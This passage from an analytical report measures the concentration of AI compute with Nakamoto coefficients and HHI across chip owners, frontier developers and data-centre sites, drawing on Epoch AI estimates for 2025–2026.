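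The right reference total depends on the question. The first row is the natural choice for studying rivalry between frontier developers, but it leaves out most of the market available to a hospital or university that wants to rent chips from anyone. Chips that are not yet installed matter little in an outage this week, but they matter a good deal for who will be ahead in six months.

The reference total also grows quickly, so every share needs a date. At the growth rates given in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a company that had 10% of the world's AI compute in mid-2025 and bought no more for a year would have had 3.8% by mid-2026. Its share of agentic inference capacity would have dropped from 10% to 2.2%.

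Frontier developers' compute, however, has been growing faster than the total. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the world total, and have about 80% within five years. On the same assumptions, they would pass half after a little over three years, and the coefficient for all compute in use would then be 2 at the 50% threshold.

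### The share whose loss would do harm

People who worry about outages or boycotts need a threshold based on how much compute the world can do without. If a fifth of all compute is idle or doing work that can wait, the threshold is 20%, because losing more than that would force users to give up something they need. The largest of the six hypothetical companies exceeds 20% by itself, so the coefficient is 1 instead of 3.

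The amount of slack is unknown, but it was probably small in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that supply was tight and that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30%.

The threshold also depends on how long the compute is unavailable. A company that can withhold 20% of compute for a day has much less power than one that can withhold it for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. If deliveries continued at that pace, new chips would make up for the loss of a fifth of the stock in about two months, and for the loss of half in about four and a half.

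Even a well-chosen global threshold can miss those who would be hurt most. A developer that rents all its chips from one provider loses all its compute if that provider cuts it off, even if the provider has only 3% of the world's compute. For that developer, the relevant figure is the provider's share of the developer's own supply.

### Enough compute for one frontier training run

Another option is to replace the percentage with a fixed amount of compute that lets its holder do something important. The obvious candidate is training one frontier model. To find out how many chips that takes, divide the number of calculations in the training run by the number that one chip can do in the time available:

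$$n = \frac{C}{p \times u \times t}$$

Here C is the size of the run in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), p is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed the chip achieves in practice), and t is the length of the run in seconds.

The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the calculation is:

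$$n = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 145{,}000$$

So a developer would need around 145,000 H100s. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 145,000 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 73,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 193,000 |
| 50% utilisation | 116,000 |
| 50 days | 289,000 |
| 200 days | 72,000 |
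| Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 289,000 |
| Run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 723,000 |

The 8-bit figure uses the peak speed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 1,979 trillion operations per second. The requirement ranges from 29,000 chips under all the favourable assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation and 200 days) to 386,000 under all the unfavourable ones (16-bit, 30% and 50 days). The calculation is accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

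The two larger runs are included because Grok 4 is an old reference point. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, so one year of growth from Grok 4 would bring a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs, which don't need more chips, have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but that may end after 2027.

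In December 2025, all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates had enough compute for a training run of Grok 4's size, including the smallest, xAI, with over 600,000 H100e. Four had enough for a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But no developer can devote all its compute to one run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. If each developer could spare half, all five could still have matched Grok 4, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have done the 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run. All five have probably added a lot of compute since.

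### Who could do it alone

The Nakamoto coefficient is the size of the smallest group of holders whose combined compute passes a threshold. If the threshold is the 145,000 H100s needed for a frontier run, the coefficient is one as soon as any single holder has that many, so it is more useful to count how many holders could do the run alone.

Suppose the world has 16 million H100e. If one company owns 60% and five others own 8% each, the Nakamoto coefficient at half is 1, yet each of the six could train a model like Grok 4 on its own. If 110 companies have equal shares, the coefficient is 56 and all 110 could train such a model. If 1,000 companies have equal shares, the coefficient rises to 501, but none could train one, because each has only 16,000 H100e.

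A regulator would use the count of capable holders to know how many companies to watch, and a low count would make that work easier. Someone worried about a single company dominating AI would hope for a high count. Neither can work out the count from the coefficient.

Which holders could do a large training run alone also depends on how they are counted. OpenAI and Anthropic can do one only while their cloud providers allow it, so a count by owner would leave both out. It would also include cloud companies that may have no intention of training a frontier model. A count by facility would include the Abilene campus, which has about seven times the compute needed for such a run. Holders that are too small to qualify could still pool their chips, as Kryś and colleagues point out.

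The threshold of 145,000 H100s was 0.9% of the world's total of 16 million at the end of 2025, so at most 110 holders could have met it. If the compute used in training runs keeps growing fivefold a year while the world's compute triples, that maximum will fall to 66 after one year and 40 after two, unless the runs also get longer.

### The nearest published measurements

As of late 2026, searches of the web and research preprints found no published Nakamoto coefficient for AI compute. The closest work either measures the concentration of AI compute in other ways or measures something else.

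Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each stage of the AI supply chain, using shares of markets rather than of chips. The HHI is 1,410 for cloud platforms and about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, compared with 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and the maximum of 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips. The limits worked out in the previous section imply that no cloud company has a majority of its market, though two together might, and that at least three providers are needed for a majority of frontier-model use.

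*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks companies by their position in a network of supply relationships. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic are among the most central. The ranking can reveal dependencies that a list of shares would miss, but the network is incomplete because it comes from public sources. The ranking also doesn't show how many companies it would take to reach any threshold.

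The closest measure to a Nakamoto coefficient in AI comes from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens for AI work. Bittensor consists of separate marketplaces called subnets, each for one kind of task, such as translation. Some participants do the work and others score it, with more weight given to scores from those with more stake. The design resists collusion as long as the colluders have no more than half the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined all 64 active subnets between March 2023 and February 2025 and calculated the smallest group of wallets (accounts that hold tokens) with 51% of the stake in each.

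In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets were enough. Lui and Sun also tested capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile, which raised the typical requirement from between 1 and 2% of wallets to about 20%.

Percentages of wallets are hard to interpret, though, because subnets vary in size. One per cent is three wallets in a subnet of 300 but 200 wallets in a subnet of 20,000, and getting 200 people to collude is much harder. One person can also own many wallets, so even the number of wallets can overstate how hard it is to collude. Bittensor changed its rules the day after the data ends, so the results may no longer describe the network.

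The study has little bearing on who holds AI compute. Bittensor's rules make half the stake a meaningful threshold, and AI compute has no equivalent. Stake is also a deposit of tokens, so Lui and Sun's count could place a participant with many tokens and no GPUs in the decisive group while giving almost no weight to one with many GPUs and few tokens.

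## Concentration by provider

The owner of an AI chip, its operator and its user can be three different companies. The owner bought the chip, the operator decides which customers get time on it, and the user chooses what it computes. CoreWeave, for example, owns several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft was almost certainly CoreWeave's largest customer in early 2026, with 45% of its revenue. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Microsoft rents out some of the compute it gets from specialist AI clouds like CoreWeave. The same chip could therefore count toward the total for CoreWeave, Microsoft or Microsoft's customer.

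Public data are good enough to calculate a Nakamoto coefficient for owners and for a few large users, but not for operators. The coefficients and HHIs in this section are new calculations from Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025.

### How Epoch AI works out who owns what

Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the number of AI chips each designer has sold and divides it among the buyers. This is easy for chips that cloud companies design for themselves. *Methodology* assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon.

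Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company doesn't publish a list of who bought what. It says roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. In 2024 and 2025 the share was usually around half, though Nvidia didn't always include Meta. Epoch AI splits that revenue by company using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. In 2024, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

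Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share for 2025 to about 13% after checking it against capital spending. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment, which seems unlikely when the company was rapidly building AI data centres. Epoch AI put Oracle, which few analysts cover, at 7 to 8%.

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

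$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With h at one half and a discount of 5 to 10%, Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6%.

Epoch AI estimates the compute of two smaller owners, CoreWeave and xAI, from electric power instead. CoreWeave reported 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 781,000 H100e. Including chips that were probably awaiting installation brings its total to 852,000 H100e. xAI's two large sites in Memphis had about 550,000 H100e.

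Epoch AI then runs Monte Carlo simulations, which recalculate the holdings many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. It publishes the median and a range containing 90% of the results. The ranges reflect only the uncertainties included in the model. The evidence is weakest for 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity as in 2024, because most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because these companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

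### Three owners have a majority

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

These figures alone narrow the coefficient to 3 or 4 at a threshold of 50%. The four companies other than Google hold 46% together. If each held 11.5%, Google and two of them would have 48%, so a majority would take a fourth company. If their shares were less equal, three companies could be enough. Two would not be enough, because Google is the largest owner with 25%, so any two companies could hold at most 50%. Rounding leaves a small doubt about this, since two companies with 25.3% each would have a majority.

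Epoch AI puts Meta's holdings at 2.3 million H100e, or 11.5% of the 20 million sold. That leaves 59.5% for the other four hyperscalers, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold a majority unless Oracle has at least 9.5%. Oracle bought 7 to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025 and about 5% in 2024, and Nvidia supplied only about two thirds of all AI compute, so Oracle's share must be well below 9.5%. The coefficient is therefore 3.

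The company-level estimates agree. The table gives rounded medians, which is why the five hyperscalers add up to slightly more than 71%.

| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 55.0% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 66.5% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 71.5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 75.8% |
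| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 78.5% |
| Everyone else | 4.3 | 21.5% | 100% |

The coefficient would be 1 at a threshold of 20%, 2 at one third and 4 at 60%.

Google's 90% range runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e. At the bottom of that range, the top three providers would still have 53% of a slightly smaller total. At the top, Google and Microsoft together would have 45%, which is short of a majority. Uncertainty about Google therefore can't change the coefficient by itself. Amazon and Meta are close enough that their order might be reversed, but the coefficient would stay the same because Google, Microsoft and Meta also have a majority.

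The named owners in the table contribute 1,270 points to the HHI. The rest depends on how the remaining 21.5% is divided. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute, so it is reasonable to assume that no unnamed owner is bigger. The remainder can then add at most about 90 points, which puts the HHI between 1,270 and 1,360, equivalent to between seven and eight owners of equal size.

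Epoch AI first reported that the five companies had about two thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, and that older figure is still in circulation. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) probably explains why it differs from the newer one. Until 15 April 2026, Epoch AI did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around a million H100e. The five companies' 14.2 million H100e is 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20 million. The coefficient is 3 with either total.

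The rise from 63% to 71% may not have continued into 2026. In the quarter that ended in January, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue fell to slightly over half, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth.

### "China" and "Other" are not owners

Epoch AI's data also include a "China" category, with just over 5% of the total. It covers all purchases by mainland Chinese companies through official channels, including all of Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI hasn't yet divided these chips among individual buyers and stresses that the label doesn't mean the Chinese government owns them. Grouping the companies would make sense in a study of what the Chinese state could command, but in a list of providers it makes separate companies look like one.

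Smuggled chips are a separate category. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Most seem to have gone through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. These chips would otherwise be counted under "Other", so a higher smuggling estimate raises China's total without changing the figures for the three largest owners.

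"Other" is even more mixed. Dozens of neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) may own most of its Nvidia compute. The category also includes scientific institutions, such as the US national laboratories, and firms that buy chips for their own use, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Some chips are in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own.

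Treating these categories as single owners would distort the results. If "China" and "Other" each counted as one company, the HHI would be about 1,570. The coefficient would still be 3, but only because "Other" would replace Amazon as the third-largest holder. On a chart that shows the five hyperscalers and groups everyone else together, that group has 29% and appears to be the largest owner. The coefficient calculated from that chart would be 2, with a majority made up of Google and several dozen unrelated organisations.

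### Operators

Nobody appears to have published shares of AI compute by operator. The nearest substitute is spending on cloud services. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports, using Synergy Research Group figures, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of worldwide enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in that quarter. But this figure includes ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI chips, and it leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use.

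That omission is large. Meta has the fourth-largest stock of AI compute but no cloud division, so customers couldn't rent chips from it in 2025. Google rents out only part of what it owns. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million H100e of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025. Google says that around half of its AI compute served its cloud business, but that half includes compute for companies paying to use Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI's central guess is that Google DeepMind's models used 35% of that half. That would leave about 1.1 million H100e, less than a quarter of what Google owned, for renting to outsiders and running other developers' models.

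An operator list that counted only compute outsiders can rent would therefore differ considerably from the owner list. Google might not come first, because Microsoft and Amazon own less compute but may rent out more of it. Calculating a coefficient would require a similar breakdown for each large owner, and even Google's breakdown depends on guesswork.

### Five large users

Epoch AI estimates compute by user for the five American developers it believes had the most at the end of 2025. It lists SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI, as SpaceXAI.

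| User | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have 54% of the compute in this table, so the coefficient is 2. The HHI is about 2,220, which corresponds to 4.5 equal users. The lowest possible HHI for five users is 2,000, when they all have equal shares.

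The five together have only 31% of the 20 million H100e of AI compute sold by then. Epoch AI's list also omits Chinese developers.

The evidence behind the five medians varies widely in quality. It is best for OpenAI, because the company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into H100e by assuming that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for installation time. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

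Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute relies on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI is a rival with an incentive to distort the figure, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then assumes that about half of that power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the main problem is estimating how their parent companies divide up their chips. Epoch AI multiplies Google's 4.98 million H100e by the fraction in operation (69%) and by DeepMind's estimated share of the running chips (46%, but possibly from 32% to 67%). It uses a similar method for Meta, which also uses its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI calls its estimate of Meta Superintelligence Labs' share "vibe-sy".

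### Could the coefficient be 3?

The coefficient for the five users would be 3 if the two largest had half of the total or less. A simple test is to move one estimate at a time to the top or bottom of its range and leave the other four at their medians. The coefficient is still 2 in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, Meta is at the top of its range and overtakes DeepMind, but Meta and OpenAI together have only 49.95% of the larger total, so the coefficient is 3.

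If OpenAI had 1.25 million H100e, OpenAI and DeepMind would together have just over half, at 50.3%. If both were at the bottom of their ranges, the two largest users would be OpenAI and Anthropic, with a combined 48%.

The best estimate of the coefficient is still 2, but the ranges also allow 3. A coefficient of 1 is ruled out because no user could have a majority alone. Even DeepMind would have at most 44%, with its compute at the top of its range and everyone else's at the bottom. A coefficient of 4 or more is ruled out because the three largest of five holders always have at least 60%.

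Epoch AI also counts two similar arrangements differently in its medians. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total. It includes the comparable compute for Anthropic's models in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it. Counting both the same way would barely change the top two's share. Adding Microsoft's compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25% and the top two's share to 57%. Removing the comparable compute, about 10% of Anthropic's total, would raise the top two's share to 55%.

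### How renting connects the two lists

OpenAI has the most compute of the five users, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the table of owners, because both rented nearly all the compute they used. Most of their suppliers are at the top of that table.

Some large owners of compute also rent it from other companies, including smaller owners. Meta owns more compute than OpenAI uses, yet it has signed deals to rent from Google, Oracle and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, although Google is the world's largest owner of compute and owns far more than SpaceX. The State of AI puts SpaceX's nameplate capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1 gigawatt in the first.

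A new rental can change how compute is divided among users without changing who owns it. If Anthropic's rental of the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, had been in force in December 2025, SpaceXAI's share of the five users' compute would have fallen from 10% to 5%, and Anthropic's would have risen from 19% to 24%. The HHI would have been about 2,360 instead of 2,220. The coefficient would have stayed at 2, because OpenAI and DeepMind together would still have had 54%.

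Anthropic is also becoming an owner. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's partner in designing them, with a target of 1 gigawatt in 2026. That is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle or CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. If the chips arrive on schedule, Anthropic could rank sixth or higher among owners, depending on how much the others have added by then.

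All the stocks have grown so fast that the December 2025 figures are out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Google's total stock at the end of 2025. Calculating a coefficient for owners in late 2026 would require dividing those TPUs between Google and Anthropic.

### What an owner can withhold

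An owner that rents out its chips gives up some power over them, because under a fixed-term contract it normally owes the customer that capacity until the term ends. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, and Meta's deal with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031. Press reports of such deals usually give the price and length but seldom the conditions under which the owner may suspend service. A clause allowing suspension for misuse, for example, could give the owner far more power than the contract's length suggests. An owner could also break the contract and switch the machines off. The customer might win compensation but would be without those chips in the meantime.

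An owner takes the least risk by withholding compute that it hasn't yet promised to anyone, but this is still a serious threat to a fast-growing developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If its suppliers had honoured every existing contract but refused to sign new ones, OpenAI would have finished 2025 with less than a quarter of the compute it had.

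One supplier refusing alone would do less damage, because the customer could try the others. How much less depends on how much of its compute the customer gets from that supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100e from two of Amazon's Trainium sites at the end of 2025. That was 42% to 59% of Anthropic's estimated total, although Amazon had only 12.5% of the world's compute.

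Providers also depend on their customers. CoreWeave got 45% of its revenue in early 2026 from one customer and 20% from another, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so it could hardly afford to cut off either.

Owners control some compute without having to withhold it. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs a developer's model for its own cloud customers, the developer may be unable to move the chips running the model to other work, such as research. A strict user list would leave those chips out of the developer's total.

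### Joint ownership

The owner list assumes that every chip has one owner. Epoch AI attributes all of Colossus 2, SpaceX's other large data centre in Memphis, to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Investors will also co-own Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips for Stargate Abilene, but Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. As far as Epoch AI knows, OpenAI owns no part of it.

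Dividing each site's compute in proportion to the owners' stakes would reduce SpaceX's share but leave the coefficient at 3, because SpaceX isn't one of the three largest owners. The coefficient would rise to 4 only if at least a million of the 11 million H100e attributed to Google, Microsoft and Amazon belonged to someone else.

Dividing compute by ownership stake works for estimating who profits from the chips, but it can mislead about control. An investor with 40% of a joint venture may have no say over its customers, while one with 10% may be able to veto any sale. The coefficient would be too low if outside investors could veto what happens at a company's sites, because a group trying to control that compute would also need their consent. It would be too high if a single investor had decisive rights at several of the largest owners, because that investor could decide for several of them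 at once.

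## Concentration by facility

AI compute is spread over many more sites than owners. Three companies owned a majority of it at the end of 2025, while the largest data-centre campuses that together held a majority in late 2026 probably numbered more than 30. The campus count depends on what counts as one facility and on how much compute is at uncatalogued sites. The coefficients below are new calculations from Epoch AI's estimates. Each has its own date because the largest sites can double in size within months.

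### Where one site ends

Epoch AI's directory groups nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator, so a single entry can cover many buildings. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio had 12 working buildings in August 2026, on land about 8 km long, according to Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's site data. The data-centre companies QTS and Vantage own some of the buildings, but the directory counts Prometheus as one site because Meta owns the chips.

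The same rule produces three sites around Abilene. Microsoft is planning an expansion at the same street address as Oracle's Stargate campus, but the directory lists it separately, presumably because the two companies will own different chips. Oracle is also building a third site in Shackelford County, just across the county line according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The coordinates in Globaia's copy put it about 23 km from the original campus, well beyond the directory's usual limit of about 10 km. If all three are finished as planned by late 2028, they will have a combined 7.3 million H100e. A failure of the regional grid could affect all three at once.

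### Measuring a data centre from above

An ordinary rack of servers draws about 10 kilowatts, while Nvidia's standard rack of 72 AI chips draws over 100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing that much heat takes equipment so large that it usually stands beside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it.

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then counts the cooling units in high-resolution images. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its size and its number of fans. The power of the computing equipment follows from that:

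$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{number of cooling units} \times \text{capacity of each}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two fans each, the model's estimate was 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

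Permits also list backup generators, because diesel engines pollute the air. The generators' total capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls short of the peak.

Epoch AI does not need its cooling model when a company discloses its chips. A SpaceX filing describes 440,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 2 in Memphis, in servers that draw about 830 megawatts. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts, and counting each processor as about 2.5 H100e gives 1.11 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives estimates of about 850 megawatts based on the site's cooling equipment and about 900 based on its gas turbines.

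For most sites, the chip type is a guess based on what the owner was buying about three months earlier. A wrong guess can distort a site's compute estimate more than an error in its power estimate. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre had 130,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) as of January. By September, it had lowered its estimate for the same date to 32,000 and listed the site's chip as the H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e.

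Epoch AI reckons that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site listed at 1,000 megawatts, that is a range of about 710 to 1,400. Some early errors were larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The current estimate for the working building is 369 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat that step.

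### Eight campuses in June 2026

On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI published capacities for individual sites that are complete enough to calculate an exact coefficient. Excluding a test entry that duplicates a Google site, 39 sites were operating on that date, with a combined capacity of 7.7 million H100e. The eight largest sites had more than half of that capacity.

| Site | H100e | Share of the 39 sites | Running total |
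|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 760,000 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 690,000 | 9.0% | 18.8% |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 560,000 | 7.3% | 26.1% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 510,000 | 6.6% | 32.7% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | 5.8% | 38.6% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 370,000 | 4.8% | 43.4% |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | 310,000 | 4.0% | 47.4% |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 280,000 | 3.6% | 51.0% |

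DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia is also at 280,000, so it could equally well be ranked eighth. The HHI is about 460, which is equivalent to 22 sites of equal size. The provider layer is equivalent to seven or eight owners of equal size.

The factor of 1.4 has little effect on this result. If Prometheus or New Carlisle were smaller than estimated by that factor, the coefficient would rise to 9. If any one site were larger than estimated by up to the same factor, the coefficient would not fall to 7. An error that affected every site equally would not change the shares.

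The choice of unit matters much more. The next table applies the 50% threshold to the same 39 sites, grouped in five ways.

| Unit | Nakamoto coefficient, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building | 17 to about 43 |
| Campus | 8 |
| Metropolitan area | 6 |
| Grid-balancing region | 3 |
| Synchronised grid | 1 |

The number of buildings needed for a majority is given as a range because building counts are known only for some sites. The upper bound is about 43, the number of buildings on the eight campuses needed for a majority, with Nusajaya as the eighth. The lower bound is 17, which assumes that every site with an unknown count has one building. Compute per building varies widely. In the spring, Colossus 2 had over 550,000 H100e in one building, while New Carlisle's 16 buildings averaged 43,000 each.

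Grouping by metropolitan area combines neighbouring campuses even when they have different owners. Prometheus and three Google sites around Columbus, Ohio, have about 1.28 million H100e, and the two Colossus sites in Memphis have 840,000. The six metropolitan areas are Columbus, Memphis, the areas around New Carlisle, Abilene and Fairwater Wisconsin, and either Omaha or Jackson, Mississippi.

For electricity, the natural unit is the balancing-authority area. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) defines it as a region where one organisation balances generation and consumption and manages power flows with its neighbours. Based on site locations, about 26% of the sample's compute is in PJM, which covers Ohio, Virginia and much of the region around them. MISO, in the central United States, has 17%, and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texan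 grid, has 14%. Together the three have 58%.

PJM and MISO both belong to the Eastern Interconnection, a network of synchronized generators that covers most of the eastern half of the country. It contains about 70% of the sample. But a failure of the whole network would be highly unusual, so a coefficient of 1 for this unit is less alarming than it looks.

### The sample in late November

By 30 November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest by power held 28% of the total: Colossus 2 (1,246 megawatts), New Carlisle (1,037), Abilene (824), Prometheus (676) and Fairwater Atlanta (636). By computing capacity, Colossus 2 led with 1.475 million H100e, followed by Abilene with just over a million.

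Three days earlier, Epoch AI had listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1.112 million H100e, with New Carlisle as the largest site by power. SpaceX is unlikely to have switched on 300 megawatts in three days. The difference probably comes from an updated estimate, since Epoch AI had been expecting the site to reach 1,531 megawatts by February 2027. Articles that cite the directory can therefore name different sites as the world's largest, depending on the date of access.

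The November pages don't list every site, but they give a lower bound for the coefficient. DayOne Nusajaya was the fifth-largest site on 27 November, at 473 megawatts. If it was the sixth-largest on 30 November, the top six sites had 4,892 megawatts in total and no other site had more than 473. Reaching half of 15.7 gigawatts would then take at least seven more sites, so the coefficient would be at least 13.

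The coefficient also has an upper limit of 29. Fairwater Wisconsin and Google Pryor each had nearly 370 megawatts by September, which brings the total for eight sites to about 5,630. The other 91 sites average 111 megawatts, so the 21 largest of them must average at least that much. Adding those 21 to the eight is enough to reach the coefficient's threshold.

### Sites missing from the sample

The increase from 8 in June to at least 13 in November doesn't show that compute was spreading out, because Epoch AI's coverage also grew, from 75 sites in early August to 86 in mid-September and 99 by the end of November.

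Later data for the same date separate the two effects. In Globaia's September copy, the tracked total for 1 June is 12.0 million H100e, compared with 7.7 million in the table published in June. Some of the difference arises because the later series spreads each site's growth over time, but most of it probably comes from newly added sites. With the later data, the coefficient for 1 June is at least 10 instead of 8.

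Epoch AI gives priority to sites with the most computing capacity, and large sites are also more likely to appear in news reports and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives an inclusion threshold of roughly 100 megawatts once a site is complete, and a lower threshold outside the United States. A sample with too many large sites makes compute look more concentrated than it is. Coverage is also mostly limited to sites that opened in 2024 or later. Amazon's standard buildings are another gap because they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

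Epoch AI estimates that the directory covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. At the central estimate, the tracked sites together hold less than half of the total, so the data can't provide an upper limit on how many sites it takes to reach a majority. The data can still provide a lower limit, assuming that no missing site is larger than Nusajaya and that missing sites have about as much compute per megawatt as tracked ones.

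| Share of world compute covered | Implied world IT power | Fewest sites that could hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 19.9 gigawatts | 17 |
| 46% | 34.1 gigawatts | 32 |
| 30% | 52.3 gigawatts | 51 |

The true number could easily be two or three times the minimum, because the calculation counts every site below the top six as having 473 megawatts, when most have far less.

A threshold of 10% of the world's compute gives a much lower count. At the central estimate of coverage, the four largest campuses have about 11%, so the coefficient is 4. If the directory covers 79%, the two largest campuses reach the threshold.

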